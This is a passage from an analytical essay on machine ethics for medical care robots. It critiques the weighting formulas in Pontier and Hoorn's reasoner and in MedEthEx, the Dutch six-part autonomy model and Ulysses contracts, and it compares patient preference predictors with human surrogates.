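| Life-saving antibiotic, out of irrational fear | +1, +1, −0.5 | −1, −1, +0.5 | 0.76 | −0.76 | Try again |
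| Life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | +1, +1, −0.5 | −1, −1, +1 | 0.76 | 1.74 | Accept |
| Antibiotic against mild complications, for religious reasons | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, +1 | 0.13 | 2.37 | Accept |
| Drug for the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, +0.5, −0.5 | 0, −0.5, +0.5 | −0.24 | 0.24 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy, because he denies having cancer | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | 0.13 | −0.13 | Try again |
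| Surgery on a facial growth, apparently out of depression | 0, +1, −0.5 | 0, −1, +0.5 | 0.02 | −0.02 | Try again |

Some of the scores printed in the paper differ slightly from these, though not by enough to change any verdict. The paper gives −0.8 instead of −0.76 for accepting the frightened man's refusal and 1.70 instead of 1.74 for accepting the religious man's, probably because of rounding. It also gives 0.26 instead of 0.24 in the virus case and 0.04 instead of 0.02 in the facial-growth case, with matching differences for the opposite actions. No single beneficence weight produces both 0.26 and 0.04, since the first requires a weight of 0.48 and the second 0.54.

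### Why the weights needed an extra rule

The rule would still be needed with different weights. Suppose autonomy has a weight of 1 and the other two weights add up to S. In the cancer case, trying again scores −0.5 + 0.5S and accepting scores 0.5 − 0.5S, so trying again scores higher only if S is above 1. In the case of the religious man with the deadly infection, accepting scores 1 − S and trying again scores −0.5 + S, so accepting scores higher only if S is below 0.75. No value of S meets both conditions. Giving autonomy a larger weight doesn't help, because it raises both limits in the same proportion.

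MedEthEx's scores produced the same contradiction. In the four cases that the two systems share, Pontier and Hoorn's values are exactly half of the Andersons'. The two life-saving antibiotic cases do not need the rule, since the frightened man's case requires only that S be above 0.5, and S = 0.6 would give the right verdict for both men. The cancer patient's case creates the contradiction. He has less to lose than the frightened man, but a second attempt to persuade him reduces his autonomy just as much. Harm and benefit therefore need larger weights to outweigh that reduction, and those weights are too large to give the right verdict for the religious man.

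Pontier and Hoorn acknowledge that the Andersons had predicted this problem and point out that the other five cases do not need the rule. Learning the weights from examples would not solve the problem either, because no training method can find fixed weights for a plain sum when none exist. Some addition is necessary, such as argumentation theory, which studies how arguments support and defeat one another. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, combines this theory with machine learning.

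Any bonus above 1.02 points would give the right verdict for the religious man, and with 2 points no amount of harm or lost benefit on this scale can outweigh a fully autonomous refusal. In effect, the program first checks whether the refusal is fully autonomous and weighs the principles only if it is not. METHAD lacked such a check.

### When 0.99 is not enough

The bonus applies only if the autonomy value is exactly 1. If the program gives accepting the religious man's refusal an autonomy value of 0.99, the action loses the bonus and another hundredth of a point. Its score drops from 1.74 to −0.27, and the program recommends trying again. A robot that estimated this value from a conversation would hardly ever get exactly 1, so in practice the bonus might never apply.

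This is stricter than the definition of autonomy that Pontier and Hoorn use. The definition they use, like MedEthEx's, requires only sufficient understanding and sufficient freedom from constraints, so it allows some doubt and some influence. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, points out that the abilities behind a decision come in degrees, and that few people would count as competent if no imperfection were allowed.

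One repair would be to enter 1 for every patient who passes a lower threshold. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets such a threshold, but somebody still has to judge whether the patient has passed it. Buchanan and Brock (1990), in *Competence and incompetence*, argue that this judgment is a central part of the ethical analysis, not simply a factual finding. If they are right, whoever enters the 1 has made much of the moral decision before the program calculates anything.

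Another repair would be to separate how autonomous the refusal is from the probability that this judgment is right. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the religious man's refusal is fully autonomous and a 1% chance that it deserves only 0.5. The average score for accepting it is then 0.99 × 1.74 − 0.01 × 0.76, or about 1.71, and the program accepts. It would accept at any probability of full autonomy above about 61%. But this threshold depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 10 points, a 15% probability would be enough. In the original program, 2 points and 10 points have the same effect, but here the choice between them would determine how much doubt about a patient's autonomy is acceptable when his life is at risk.

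At lower stakes, the formula handles doubt about the patient's autonomy much better. When the antibiotic would prevent only mild complications, the verdict on the man's refusal stays "accept" without any bonus until his autonomy value falls to 0.76. If the harm and the benefit were halved, the value could fall to 0.13. So the weighted sum requires more autonomy as the stakes rise, until even a value of 1 is not enough without the bonus.

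Buchanan and Brock similarly think that a patient needs greater decision-making ability for a riskier decision, although the program wasn't designed to express this view. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications on this question. Of these, 22, including Buchanan and Brock's, supported such a sliding standard, and another 12 held that only the amount of evidence for capacity should rise with the risk. If a clinician applied the sliding standard before entering a value for autonomy, Pontier and Hoorn's program would count the danger twice, first in the autonomy value and then under non-maleficence.

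Critics of the sliding standard object that it lets doctors require more competence whenever they disagree with a patient, and that a patient could then be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. The second objection also applies to the reasoner, because all six cases begin with a refusal. The reasoner would never assess a man who swallowed the antibiotic out of an irrational fear of his doctor. Den Hartogh argues that a patient who is not competent to refuse is not competent to consent either, so a "yes" at the second attempt would still need a legal representative's agreement. A frightened man might not need that agreement if the conversation had removed his fear, but the reasoner cannot record whether it did.

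den Hartogh himself would drop the threshold. He would openly weigh the harm, the patient's abilities, the infringement of autonomy and the importance of the decision in terms of the patient's own values. This is close to Pontier and Hoorn's formula without the bonus, but with a term that they lack. That term would help the religious man, whose refusal expresses what matters most to him. It would not guarantee that the refusal stands, and den Hartogh accepts that his view undermines the sharp distinction between soft and hard paternalism.

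The verdict in the facial-growth case is fragile because the two scores are so close. Trying again scores 0.02 and accepting scores −0.02. The verdict flips if the weight of beneficence falls below 0.5, or if the doctor expects the surgery to bring 96% of the greatest possible benefit instead of all of it. Nobody can estimate an operation's effect on a man's whole life that precisely.

### What six matching verdicts prove

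By the standards of the field, Pontier and Hoorn tested their program fairly well. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer (2020) surveyed systems of this kind and found that more than half had no evaluation or only an informal one, and found no benchmarks for checking whether such a system works. Comparing a program with experts is a reasonable substitute, although experts can disagree deeply.

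The comparison is still weak evidence, because Pontier and Hoorn took the value of every action from the same ethicists whose verdicts they wanted to match. The hardest question about the frightened man is whether his fear makes his refusal less than fully autonomous, and the program receives the answer as an input of 0.5. The agreement therefore shows that the formula can combine the experts' judgements as they did, but not that it could make those judgements about a new patient.

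The cases weren't independent of the weights either. Four of the six are the cases MedEthEx learned its rule from, and Pontier and Hoorn used that rule to order the weights. They added the bonus after seeing the formula fail on the religious man, and they held back no cases for testing.

Many other weights would have worked as well. With the bonus in place, the program matches all six verdicts if the weight of beneficence is between 0.5 and 1 and the sum of beneficence and non-maleficence is between 1 and 1.75. Weights of 0.9 for beneficence and 0.3 for non-maleficence meet these conditions, although they reverse the order that Pontier and Hoorn defend. The six cases cannot show which order is right because in each of them the harm at stake is either equal to the benefit or zero.

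Pontier and Hoorn's program and MedEthEx can give different answers when a treatment would prevent harm but bring no other benefit. For example, the tablet for the woman with high blood pressure may prevent harm without making her feel any better. Suppose she refuses it because she mistakes it for an antibiotic she finished last week, and the risk counts as some harm but not severe harm. Trying again scores 0.37 − 0.5 = −0.13 and accepting scores 0.13, so Pontier and Hoorn's program accepts her mistaken refusal. MedEthEx would have the doctor try again, because her refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm.

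The two systems differ on only this one of MedEthEx's 18 possible cases. But the answer from Pontier and Hoorn's system contradicts the principle that any violation of non-maleficence justifies a challenge, which was their reason for ranking that duty above beneficence. Following the principle here would require giving non-maleficence a weight above 1, and it would then outweigh autonomy. The change would be workable, because the bonus would still protect fully autonomous refusals, but the protection would then come from that extra rule and not from giving autonomy the highest weight.

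### Pontier and Hoorn's own doubts

Pontier and Hoorn question whether any patient is ever fully autonomous. They wonder in particular whether a religious leader is pressuring the religious man, which would count as an outside constraint. Under their formula, if the suspected pressure lowers his autonomy value even slightly, he loses the bonus, and the program recommends pressing him to take the antibiotic. Almost everyone acquires their deepest beliefs partly from other people, so a program that treats all such influence as a constraint would give religious patients little protection. On a relational view of autonomy, his community may help make the decision his own.

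Pontier and Hoorn note that a fully autonomous request for euthanasia would have the same three values as the religious man's refusal, so the program would favour granting it. Active euthanasia is illegal in many countries. Where it is legal, the law usually requires hopeless suffering, but pain counts as an inner constraint under the definition of autonomy they use, so a patient who met the legal condition would not count as fully autonomous. If his autonomy value were 0.5 and the other values stayed the same, the program would oppose his request. Pontier and Hoorn also question whether letting such a patient die would harm him at all. If it would not, the other values would have to change.

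The program's three input values also don't distinguish refusing treatment from asking someone else to act. The religious man wants others to leave him alone, which is a matter of negative autonomy. A patient who requests euthanasia wants somebody to act, and that person may have reasons to decline. Many people would treat the two cases differently even if the patients were equally clear-headed and the outcome was the same.

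Pontier and Hoorn also suspect that most lay people would question a refusal of life-saving medicine, and say that questioning it would hardly seem inhuman. Later research on public opinion supports them to some extent, since the public does not consider a repeated request a violation of autonomy. If trying again did not reduce autonomy, its autonomy value would be 0 instead of −0.5. Five of the six verdicts would stay the same, including the one that protects the religious man. The doubtful verdict on the virus patient would change, because trying again would score 0.26 and accepting 0.24.

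Despite these doubts, Pontier and Hoorn defend strict ethical codes for professionals and for programs that advise them. For companion robots, they suggest giving moral reasoning a bit less weight and perhaps treating moral goals like the robot's other goals, partly because audiences often like naughty characters and may find morally perfect ones boring. This is a poor reason in care, because a companion robot may be alone with a patient when she refuses something. Once the robot adds its other goals to the sum, 2 points may no longer be enough to protect her refusal.

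## Three Dutch court cases: autonomy divided into six parts

Pontier and Hoorn's program takes a patient's autonomy as a single number, so it cannot record whether a second conversation has calmed a frightened man or worn him down. Pontier and Guy Widdershoven, a medical ethicist at VU University Medical Center in Amsterdam, replaced that number with six in *Robots that stimulate our autonomy* (2013) and tested the new model on three Dutch court cases. In 2014, Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues restated the model in *Moral Coppélia* as part of a larger program that also simulates emotions and personality.

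### Six values and three formulas

The model has a negative and a positive half. Negative autonomy, or freedom from interference by others, consists of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity. Positive autonomy, the ability to make a considered choice, requires adequate information about the consequences of each option, the cognitive functioning to deliberate, and reflection on the values behind the choice. Each of the six parts has a value between 0 and 1, and three formulas combine them:

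autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy

positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection

negative autonomy = (weight 1 × privacy) + (weight 2 × mental integrity) + (weight 3 × physical integrity)

The 2014 paper doesn't give the three weights. They must add up to 1 for negative autonomy to range from 0 to 1, and the examples below set each to one third. For every option, the robot estimates how the six values would change and calculates the patient's resulting autonomy. The moral reasoner then uses this result alongside the scores for harm and benefit.

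The woman who refuses her blood pressure tablet because she mistakes it for an antibiotic she finished last week might score 0.3 for information, 0.9 each for cognitive functioning and reflection, and 1 for negative autonomy, since nobody is interfering with her. (These values and those in the later examples are invented.) Her autonomy is then 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1, or 0.24. If the robot explains what the tablet is, her information might rise to 0.9 while the interruption lowers her negative autonomy to 0.95, which brings her autonomy to 0.69. If the robot only repeats the reminder, her information stays at 0.3, her negative autonomy drops to perhaps 0.9, and her autonomy falls to 0.22. The model can therefore distinguish explaining from nagging, which MedEthEx could not.

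Pontier and colleagues multiply parts of autonomy when lacking one makes the others useless. A patient who knows nothing about the consequences of her options cannot make a considered choice, however clear her mind is. They also multiply the two halves of autonomy, because a patient's choice is autonomous only if she is able to decide and nobody else decides for her.

They add the parts of negative autonomy because a person can lose one and keep the others. If a camera reduces a man's privacy to 0.2 but nobody touches or pressures him, adding the parts with equal weights gives him a score of 0.73, while multiplying them gives 0.2. The sum seems closer to the truth, since he can still refuse a meal. Adding works less well for physical restraint, because a restrained patient with no physical integrity still keeps 0.67 of her negative autonomy if nobody watches or pressures her. A designer could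 give physical integrity a larger weight, but would have to specify how much larger.

### What the judges decided

The three cases date from 2008 to 2012, and the model's output matched the judge's decision in each. In one case, the options were coercion and assertive outreach, in which care workers keep seeking contact with a patient, often at home, without forcing treatment. The model selected outreach. In another, which concerned who should receive information about an adult patient, the model selected informing the care providers but not the patient's parents. In the third, an addict had signed a declaration agreeing in advance to compulsory treatment, and the model selected coercion.

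This example uses invented numbers to show how the model could reach the verdict about the parents. Suppose the patient's information is 0.7 and her cognitive functioning and reflection are both 0.8, so her autonomy is 0.45. Telling the care providers lowers her privacy to 0.8 but lets them explain her options better, which raises her information to 0.8. Her autonomy rises to 0.48. Telling her parents as well lowers her privacy to 0.4. If they contribute nothing, her autonomy falls to 0.41.

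But talking to her parents may help her reflect. If it raised her reflection from 0.8 to 0.95, her autonomy would be 0.49, and the model would choose to tell them. This gives the relational view of autonomy a place in the calculation, which is in one way a strength. It also makes an adult's right to keep her parents out of her medical affairs depend on how helpful they are, which isn't how confidentiality normally works.

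Like Pontier and Hoorn's six matches, these three are weak evidence because somebody has to supply the inputs. Here, each choice between two options takes twelve numbers and yields one verdict. The matches do show that the model can express the judges' decisions. One of these, that restricting a patient can serve his autonomy, would have been hard to express with Pontier and Hoorn's single number for autonomy.

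### Consenting in advance to coercion

English-language authors call the addict's document a self-binding directive or a Ulysses contract. Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without sailing to his death, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. A patient who signs one of these contracts agrees to compulsory care during a later crisis and tells her carers to overrule any refusal she makes then. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that supporters have recommended them mainly for bipolar disorder and addiction. An addict might ask her carers to intervene when she is about to give in to a craving.

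Dutch law has provided for self-binding since 2008, according to *Choosing to limit choice* (2012), so the rules were new when the addict's case came to court. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, describe the safeguards that apply now. The patient must have her decision-making capacity assessed when she makes the declaration. The declaration must state when compulsory treatment should begin, what kind of care she wants, how long the treatment may last, how long the document is valid and whom to contact. In the crisis, a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case, and a judge must authorise the treatment. To revoke the declaration, she must meet the same conditions as when she made it.

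Because of this last rule, she can't simply change her mind in the crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* lists this among the features that distinguish these documents from ordinary advance directives. Holding her to the declaration is easiest to defend if she lacks capacity by then, but many people want a declaration so that help comes early. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven Dutch patients who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Many interviewees valued the chance of treatment before the patient became dangerous enough for ordinary compulsory care. At that early stage she may still be able to decide for herself, and *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies this as the main concern about such directives.

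Most of the patients and professionals in the Dutch interviews saw greater autonomy as the main benefit of a declaration. One patient said that in a crisis she is "stripped of everything", and that deciding in advance leaves her some control, for example over which institution admits her. The sample was favourable because all the patients had chosen to have a declaration. Few Dutch patients have one, and the procedures for acting on it are long and complicated.

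Since 2020, a new law on compulsory mental healthcare, the Wvggz, has covered both self-binding and ordinary coercion. Nauta and Meynen explain in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* that a public prosecutor applies to a judge, who decides using an independent psychiatrist's statement and a proposed care plan. In very urgent situations, the mayor can authorise temporary compulsory care. In the ordinary procedure, the patient must have a mental disorder that creates a risk of serious harm to the patient or others. The treatment must be a last resort, likely to work and proportionate to the harm it should prevent. With a self-binding declaration, the judge instead checks whether the circumstances the patient described have arisen.

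The Wvggz also says that compulsory care should restore patients' mental health so that they regain as much autonomy as possible, which closely resembles Pontier and Widdershoven's idea. Nauta and Meynen consider this purpose valuable but report that the law has added a great deal of bureaucracy and has not yet reduced coercion, which was one of its central goals. Other countries limit compulsory care differently. In Germany, according to Gloeckler and colleagues, a valid advance refusal of psychiatric treatment binds clinicians even after involuntary commitment. A robot whose decisions match those of Dutch judges could therefore make the wrong decision in a German hospital.

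None of these procedures lets a robot order coercion, but a robot could watch for the circumstances described in the patient's declaration and alert the contact person she named. This resembles Hooker and Kim's proposal that patients consent in advance to reports about missed medicine, except that here a psychiatrist and a judge would still examine the case before anybody forced treatment on her.

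### When coercion increases the score

Suppose an addict knows what his drug does to him, so his information is 0.9, but cravings reduce his cognitive functioning and reflection to 0.4 each. Nobody interferes with him, so his negative autonomy is 1. His overall autonomy is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.144.

Compulsory treatment would lower the patient's negative autonomy to 0.6. If it works and raises his cognitive functioning and reflection to 0.8 each, his overall autonomy becomes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.346. If it fails, his overall autonomy drops to 0.086. Coercion therefore gives him more autonomy on average than leaving him alone if the chance of success exceeds about 22%. A robot that used these numbers and considered only autonomy would favour coercion even if the treatment had only a 25% chance of success.

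The ordinary Dutch procedure is much stricter. A judge must be able to reasonably expect the treatment to work, so one that usually fails could hardly qualify. The patient must also pose a risk of serious harm. The autonomy formula has no requirement of harm, so it would recommend coercing an addict who endangers nobody if treatment was likely enough to help him think clearly.

The 22% figure also doesn't account for time. Pontier and colleagues give the example of rehab, which restricts a patient's freedom for a limited period so that he can think and reflect better afterwards. Suppose the addict spends three months in compulsory treatment with an autonomy of 0.086. For the rest of the year he is free, with an autonomy of 0.576 if the treatment worked and 0.144 if it didn't. His average autonomy over the year is higher with coercion than without it if the chance of success exceeds about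 4%. Counting the long term is reasonable, but it makes almost any treatment with some hope of success look worth forcing on him.

Much of this result comes from the decision to multiply. Pontier and colleagues' reasons for multiplying imply that positive autonomy should be 0 when any of its parts is 0, but other formulas also meet that condition. One could take the lowest of the three values, since a patient's weakest ability may limit the whole decision. Or one could take the cube root of the product, so that a patient with 0.8 on all three parts gets 0.8 instead of 0.51. The table shows the addict's results under each method, again leaving out time.

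| Positive autonomy | Leave him alone | Coercion works | Coercion fails | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the three values | 0.144 | 0.346 | 0.086 | 22% |
| Lowest of the three values | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 67% |
| Cube root of the product | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.31 | Coercion never wins |

All three methods use the same facts about the addict and the same treatment, so whether coercion serves his autonomy depends on the choice of formula. The reasons given do not settle that choice, and three court cases are too few to settle it.

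Assertive outreach scores well under the original formula. If it lowers his negative autonomy only to 0.9 and has a 30% chance of working, his average autonomy is 0.246, and coercion is better only if its chance of success exceeds 62%. That fits the first court case. But if coercion had an 80% chance of working, it would be the better option under the formula from the start, even though the Wvggz allows ordinary compulsory care only when no voluntary treatment or less drastic option is available.

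The formula also leaves out the declaration that the addict signed, so two addicts with the same six values get the same result even if only one of them consented beforehand. A designer could argue that coercion interferes less with a man who asked for it, and lower his negative autonomy only to 0.8 instead of 0.6, which would reduce the required chance of success from 22% to about 8%. But the declaration matters to a judge because it gives permission, and a robot that treats it as a small adjustment to a score could also recommend coercion for somebody who never gave permission.

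### Small errors and low scores

Because the final score is a product, errors in its factors compound. If a robot overestimates information, cognitive functioning, reflection and negative autonomy by 10% each, the result is 46% too high (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). If it underestimates each by 10%, the result is 34% too low. An error that affects every option equally doesn't change which option is best for autonomy, but it can still change the robot's decision, because the moral reasoner also adds scores for harm and benefit, which the error doesn't affect.

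Errors in predicting what an option will achieve matter more. In the addict's case, if successful treatment would raise his cognitive functioning and reflection to 0.6 instead of 0.8, coercion would need a 53% chance of success. If it would raise them only to 0.5, even certain success would leave him with an autonomy of 0.135, less than he started with. Few clinicians would claim to predict a patient's ability to reflect after treatment to within 0.1.

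Multiplication has its worst effect on people with dementia. A patient whose cognitive functioning is 0.1 can never have an autonomy score above 0.1, whatever the other values are. Suppose a care home wants its robot to keep a camera running while residents bathe, which would reduce their privacy from 1 to 0 and so cut their negative autonomy by a third. This would lower the autonomy score of a resident with full positive autonomy by 0.33, but that of the resident with dementia by at most 0.033. With the 2012 weights, the camera would need a benefit of about 0.64 on a scale of 0 to 1 to be worthwhile for the first resident, but only 0.07 for the second.

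The second resident may still feel humiliated by the camera and turn away from it. Her privacy and her body matter to her whether or not she can weigh a decision, but the formula counts them only as conditions for making a choice. The harm scores might capture some of her distress if someone enters it. It would be better to count negative autonomy a second time as a separate term, so that an intrusion always carries a penalty that doesn't shrink with the patient's abilities.

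Using a single value for cognitive functioning is another weak point, because a patient's capacity varies from one decision to the next. A robot that used a stored value of 0.1 for every decision by a man with dementia would not account for this. A designer could estimate the value separately for each decision, but that requires far more assessment than reading a number from a patient's file.

Dutch law covers psychogeriatric patients, including those with dementia, in a separate act, the Wzd. Restoring autonomy is a poor justification for coercion in dementia, because treatment seldom brings back the lost abilities. In the model, coercion without any prospect of improvement always lowers a patient's autonomy score. For a patient with severe dementia, however, the score falls so little that the decision will nearly always depend on her health.

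### Berlin's warning

Pontier and colleagues took the distinction between negative and positive freedom from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). Berlin was wary of positive freedom. If a person has a "real" rational self and a lower, impulsive self, anyone who claims to know what the real self wants can force the person to do it and call the result freedom. Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justified, but he objected to the claim that it isn't really coercion if their better selves would agree to it.

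The model does record the addict's loss of negative autonomy, from 1 to 0.6. But it then multiplies the loss and the gain together, so its final number for his autonomy is more than twice as high in a locked ward as it was at home. Somebody who saw only that number would not know that he had lost anything. A robot could avoid this by reporting the loss and the gain separately. For example, it could tell a psychiatrist that treatment would take away a good deal of the man's freedom now and might help him think more clearly later. People with the authority to decide would then judge whether that exchange is acceptable.

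Widdershoven and his co-authors argue that positive autonomy is different from health. They acknowledge that carers often appeal to it when they reject a patient's unhealthy wishes and ask for a more considered choice, which tends to be healthier. But reflection can also lead people to accept a risk to their health for the sake of something they value more, as when a Jehovah's Witness consciously refuses a blood transfusion. A robot designed to support her positive autonomy would help her reflect and then accept her decision.

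The autonomy formula supports this reply up to a point. Coercion that lowers negative autonomy to 0.6 cannot increase the score of a patient whose positive autonomy is already above 0.6, because even a perfect improvement would leave her with at most 0.6. The formula therefore rules out coercing the Witness for the sake of her autonomy, since she is well informed and has thought hard about her faith. But an ordinary patient who scores 0.8 on each of information, cognitive functioning and reflection has a positive autonomy of only 0.51, so a sufficiently effective treatment could still justify overriding her.

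Even complete autonomy might not decide the case in the Witness's favor. The 2014 formula for the morality of an action omits Pontier and Hoorn's bonus for fully autonomous refusals, and under the 2012 weights, harm and benefit together can outweigh autonomy. Restoring the bonus would help her even less than it helped the religious man, because it requires an autonomy value of exactly 1, which is now harder to reach. With all six parts at 0.99, the product is only 0.96.

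The abstract of the 2013 paper, which also appears under the title *Robots That Stimulate Autonomy*, fits the reply less well. It suggests using the system when a robot has to restrict a patient's negative autonomy to stimulate her positive autonomy, for example by trying to get her to make a "healthier choice". On Widdershoven's own account, the aim should be a more considered choice. A company that measured its robot's success by how many patients took their tablets would soon overlook the difference between a healthier choice and a more considered one.

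### What the six parts leave out

In *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (2021), a broader account of how social robots affect people, the philosopher Paul Formosa argues that these robots can increase people's autonomy by helping them pursue more valuable ends, make more authentic choices and develop the competencies that autonomy requires. The robots can also have the opposite effect in each of these areas, make people's autonomy more vulnerable, or disrespect it.

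One of his examples is Sally, an elderly woman who can't move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. A robot that makes the tea lets her do something she values and couldn't do before. The six-part model doesn't count this as a gain, because it measures how well and how freely a person can choose, but not whether she has worthwhile options. The robot doesn't change her information, cognitive functioning or reflection, and if it navigates by camera, it reduces her privacy and so lowers her score.

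Formosa takes a more extreme case from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A man alone in a pit can only eat, sleep or scratch his ear, now or a little later. He may be well informed, clear-headed and reflective, and nobody interferes with him, so he could score perfectly on the six-part model. The model leaves out the range of things a person can do. This is a serious omission for care robots, because much of their usefulness, such as fetching, lifting and feeding, comes from extending that range.

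The two accounts overlap more on authenticity. For Formosa, a choice is authentic if it comes from motives that the person endorses on reflection, which is close to what Pontier and colleagues mean by reflection. He adds that oppression or manipulation can shape what people endorse, so he distinguishes nudges that prompt a person to think, such as pointing out a possible bias in her reasoning, from those that work without her noticing. A robot that waited until a patient was tired before offering her the tablet would be using the second kind. The six-part model could count this as a loss of mental integrity, but the 2014 paper doesn't define the term, so the programmer would have to decide.

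Formosa's competencies include attitudes that the six parts leave out, such as self-respect and trust in one's own ability to get things done. He cites a study in which rejection by a robot lowered people's self-esteem, and he worries that people who let a robot make most of their decisions will lose confidence and skill. Suppose a robot chooses a man's meals, clothes and bedtime for a year, always with his agreement. His six values might look fine every day, but by the end of the year he might no longer trust himself to choose. A robot that scores one decision at a time would miss this until his cognitive functioning or reflection got worse, and it would then have grounds to make even more of his decisions.

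Vulnerability and disrespect are even harder to express as levels of autonomy. Sally's autonomy score could be high until the morning a software update breaks the robot she depends on. A robot that exploited a patient's low mood to sell her an upgrade would wrong her even if she ignored the offer and her six values never changed.

Formosa doesn't say how to weigh these effects against one another, so his account can't replace the Dutch formula in a robot. A designer also can't simply add options and self-trust to the formula as two more factors to multiply. Overestimating every factor by 10% would then inflate the result by 77% instead of 46%. The robot would also have to work out from a patient's words and behaviour how far she trusts herself.

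## Predicting what a patient would choose

Every program described so far starts from numbers that someone has to supply. A doctor enters into MedEthEx whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and the Dutch model needs six values for each option, with errors in those values multiplying. A robot alone in a patient's home would have to estimate such things itself. One such estimate that researchers have studied closely is which treatment a patient who can no longer decide would have chosen. Relatives already make this estimate in hospitals, so a machine's estimates can be compared with theirs.

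### How often surrogates are right

Between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lack decision-making capacity when key decisions arise, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Most US states direct clinicians to turn to a surrogate, who is a relative or someone the patient appointed. The surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made, a standard lawyers call substituted judgment.

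A patient in a coma can't confirm a surrogate's answer, so researchers present hypothetical cases to patients who can still decide and separately ask their surrogates to guess the answers. In one case, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and recovery is unlikely. The patient says whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops, and the surrogate guesses her answer.

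The main evidence comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' choices. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and the surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, 2007). Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin whom the law would assign. Several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

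Later figures are similar on average but vary widely. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71% across studies, ranging from 33% to 100%. Evidence is mixed on whether it helps for patients and surrogates to talk beforehand. The 2006 review found no benefit, but in Daniel Sulmasy's 1994 study of 50 pairs, earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35% of pairs agreed on end-of-life care goals. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 68%, because agreeing on general goals may be harder than agreeing on whether to accept a particular treatment.

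Some of the error may come from people's own values. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a survey in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old and said what a surrogate should choose. People who wanted life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it. Even when the patient had left a directive asking for such treatment, support for treatment was 18.6 percentage points lower if the patient had dementia. Respondents were judging invented patients rather than relatives, but the result suggests that some people discount a clear written wish when they think the patient's quality of life is poor.

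### Predicting from other people's answers

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a simple rule could predict patients' choices as well as the surrogates did. Surveys had shown that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it might return them to an acceptable state, and that most do not want it if they would never again be able to reason, remember or communicate. The rule therefore predicts that a patient will want treatment if the chance of recovering those abilities is at least 1%, and will refuse it otherwise. Many of the scenarios gave no percentages, so the researchers applied the rule according to whether the wording about recovery was hopeful.

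Shalowitz and colleagues found that the rule was right in 78.5% of cases in the scenarios it could handle, and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The rule uses no information about the individual, so the surrogates' knowledge of the patient gave them no overall advantage over someone who knew only what most Americans want.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version, the patient preference predictor. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes how it would work. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public about what treatment they would want in various situations, and record facts such as age, gender and insurance status. An algorithm would learn which facts go with which preferences. A doctor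 could then enter the facts about an unconscious patient and get the probability that the patient would want a given treatment. If 90% of similar people would decline antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced Alzheimer's disease, the predictor would give a 90% chance that this patient would decline them too.

Such a predictor makes most of its mistakes about people whose views are unusual for their group. In one national survey of 1,311 US adults, 75% said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that follows the majority would be wrong about everybody who would want to be kept alive. The religious man who refuses an antibiotic is another example, because a predictor given his age and sex but not his faith would probably predict that he would take it.

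*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) describes the first predictor of this kind to use machine learning. The researchers used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large survey of ageing to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographics, a second used data that a hospital record would probably contain, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. The researchers divided the data into five parts and tested the models on each part after training them on the other four. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' choices more accurately than the participants' own partners did.

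Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode about the study, reports that partners were right around 58% of the time. The hosts add that many partners answered "I don't know". If the researchers counted those answers as errors, the gap between partners and models is partly due to partners admitting uncertainty while the models always gave an answer. The hosts also report that age, sex and similar facts predicted people's answers better than their stated values did.

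These models may have been only slightly more accurate than always guessing "yes". Clément Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) used a different sample from the same Swiss survey and found that 65.2% of respondents wanted CPR. If the share was similar in Starke and colleagues' sample, always guessing "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time. The best model would then have been about five percentage points more accurate than that guess, and the partners would have been less accurate than it.

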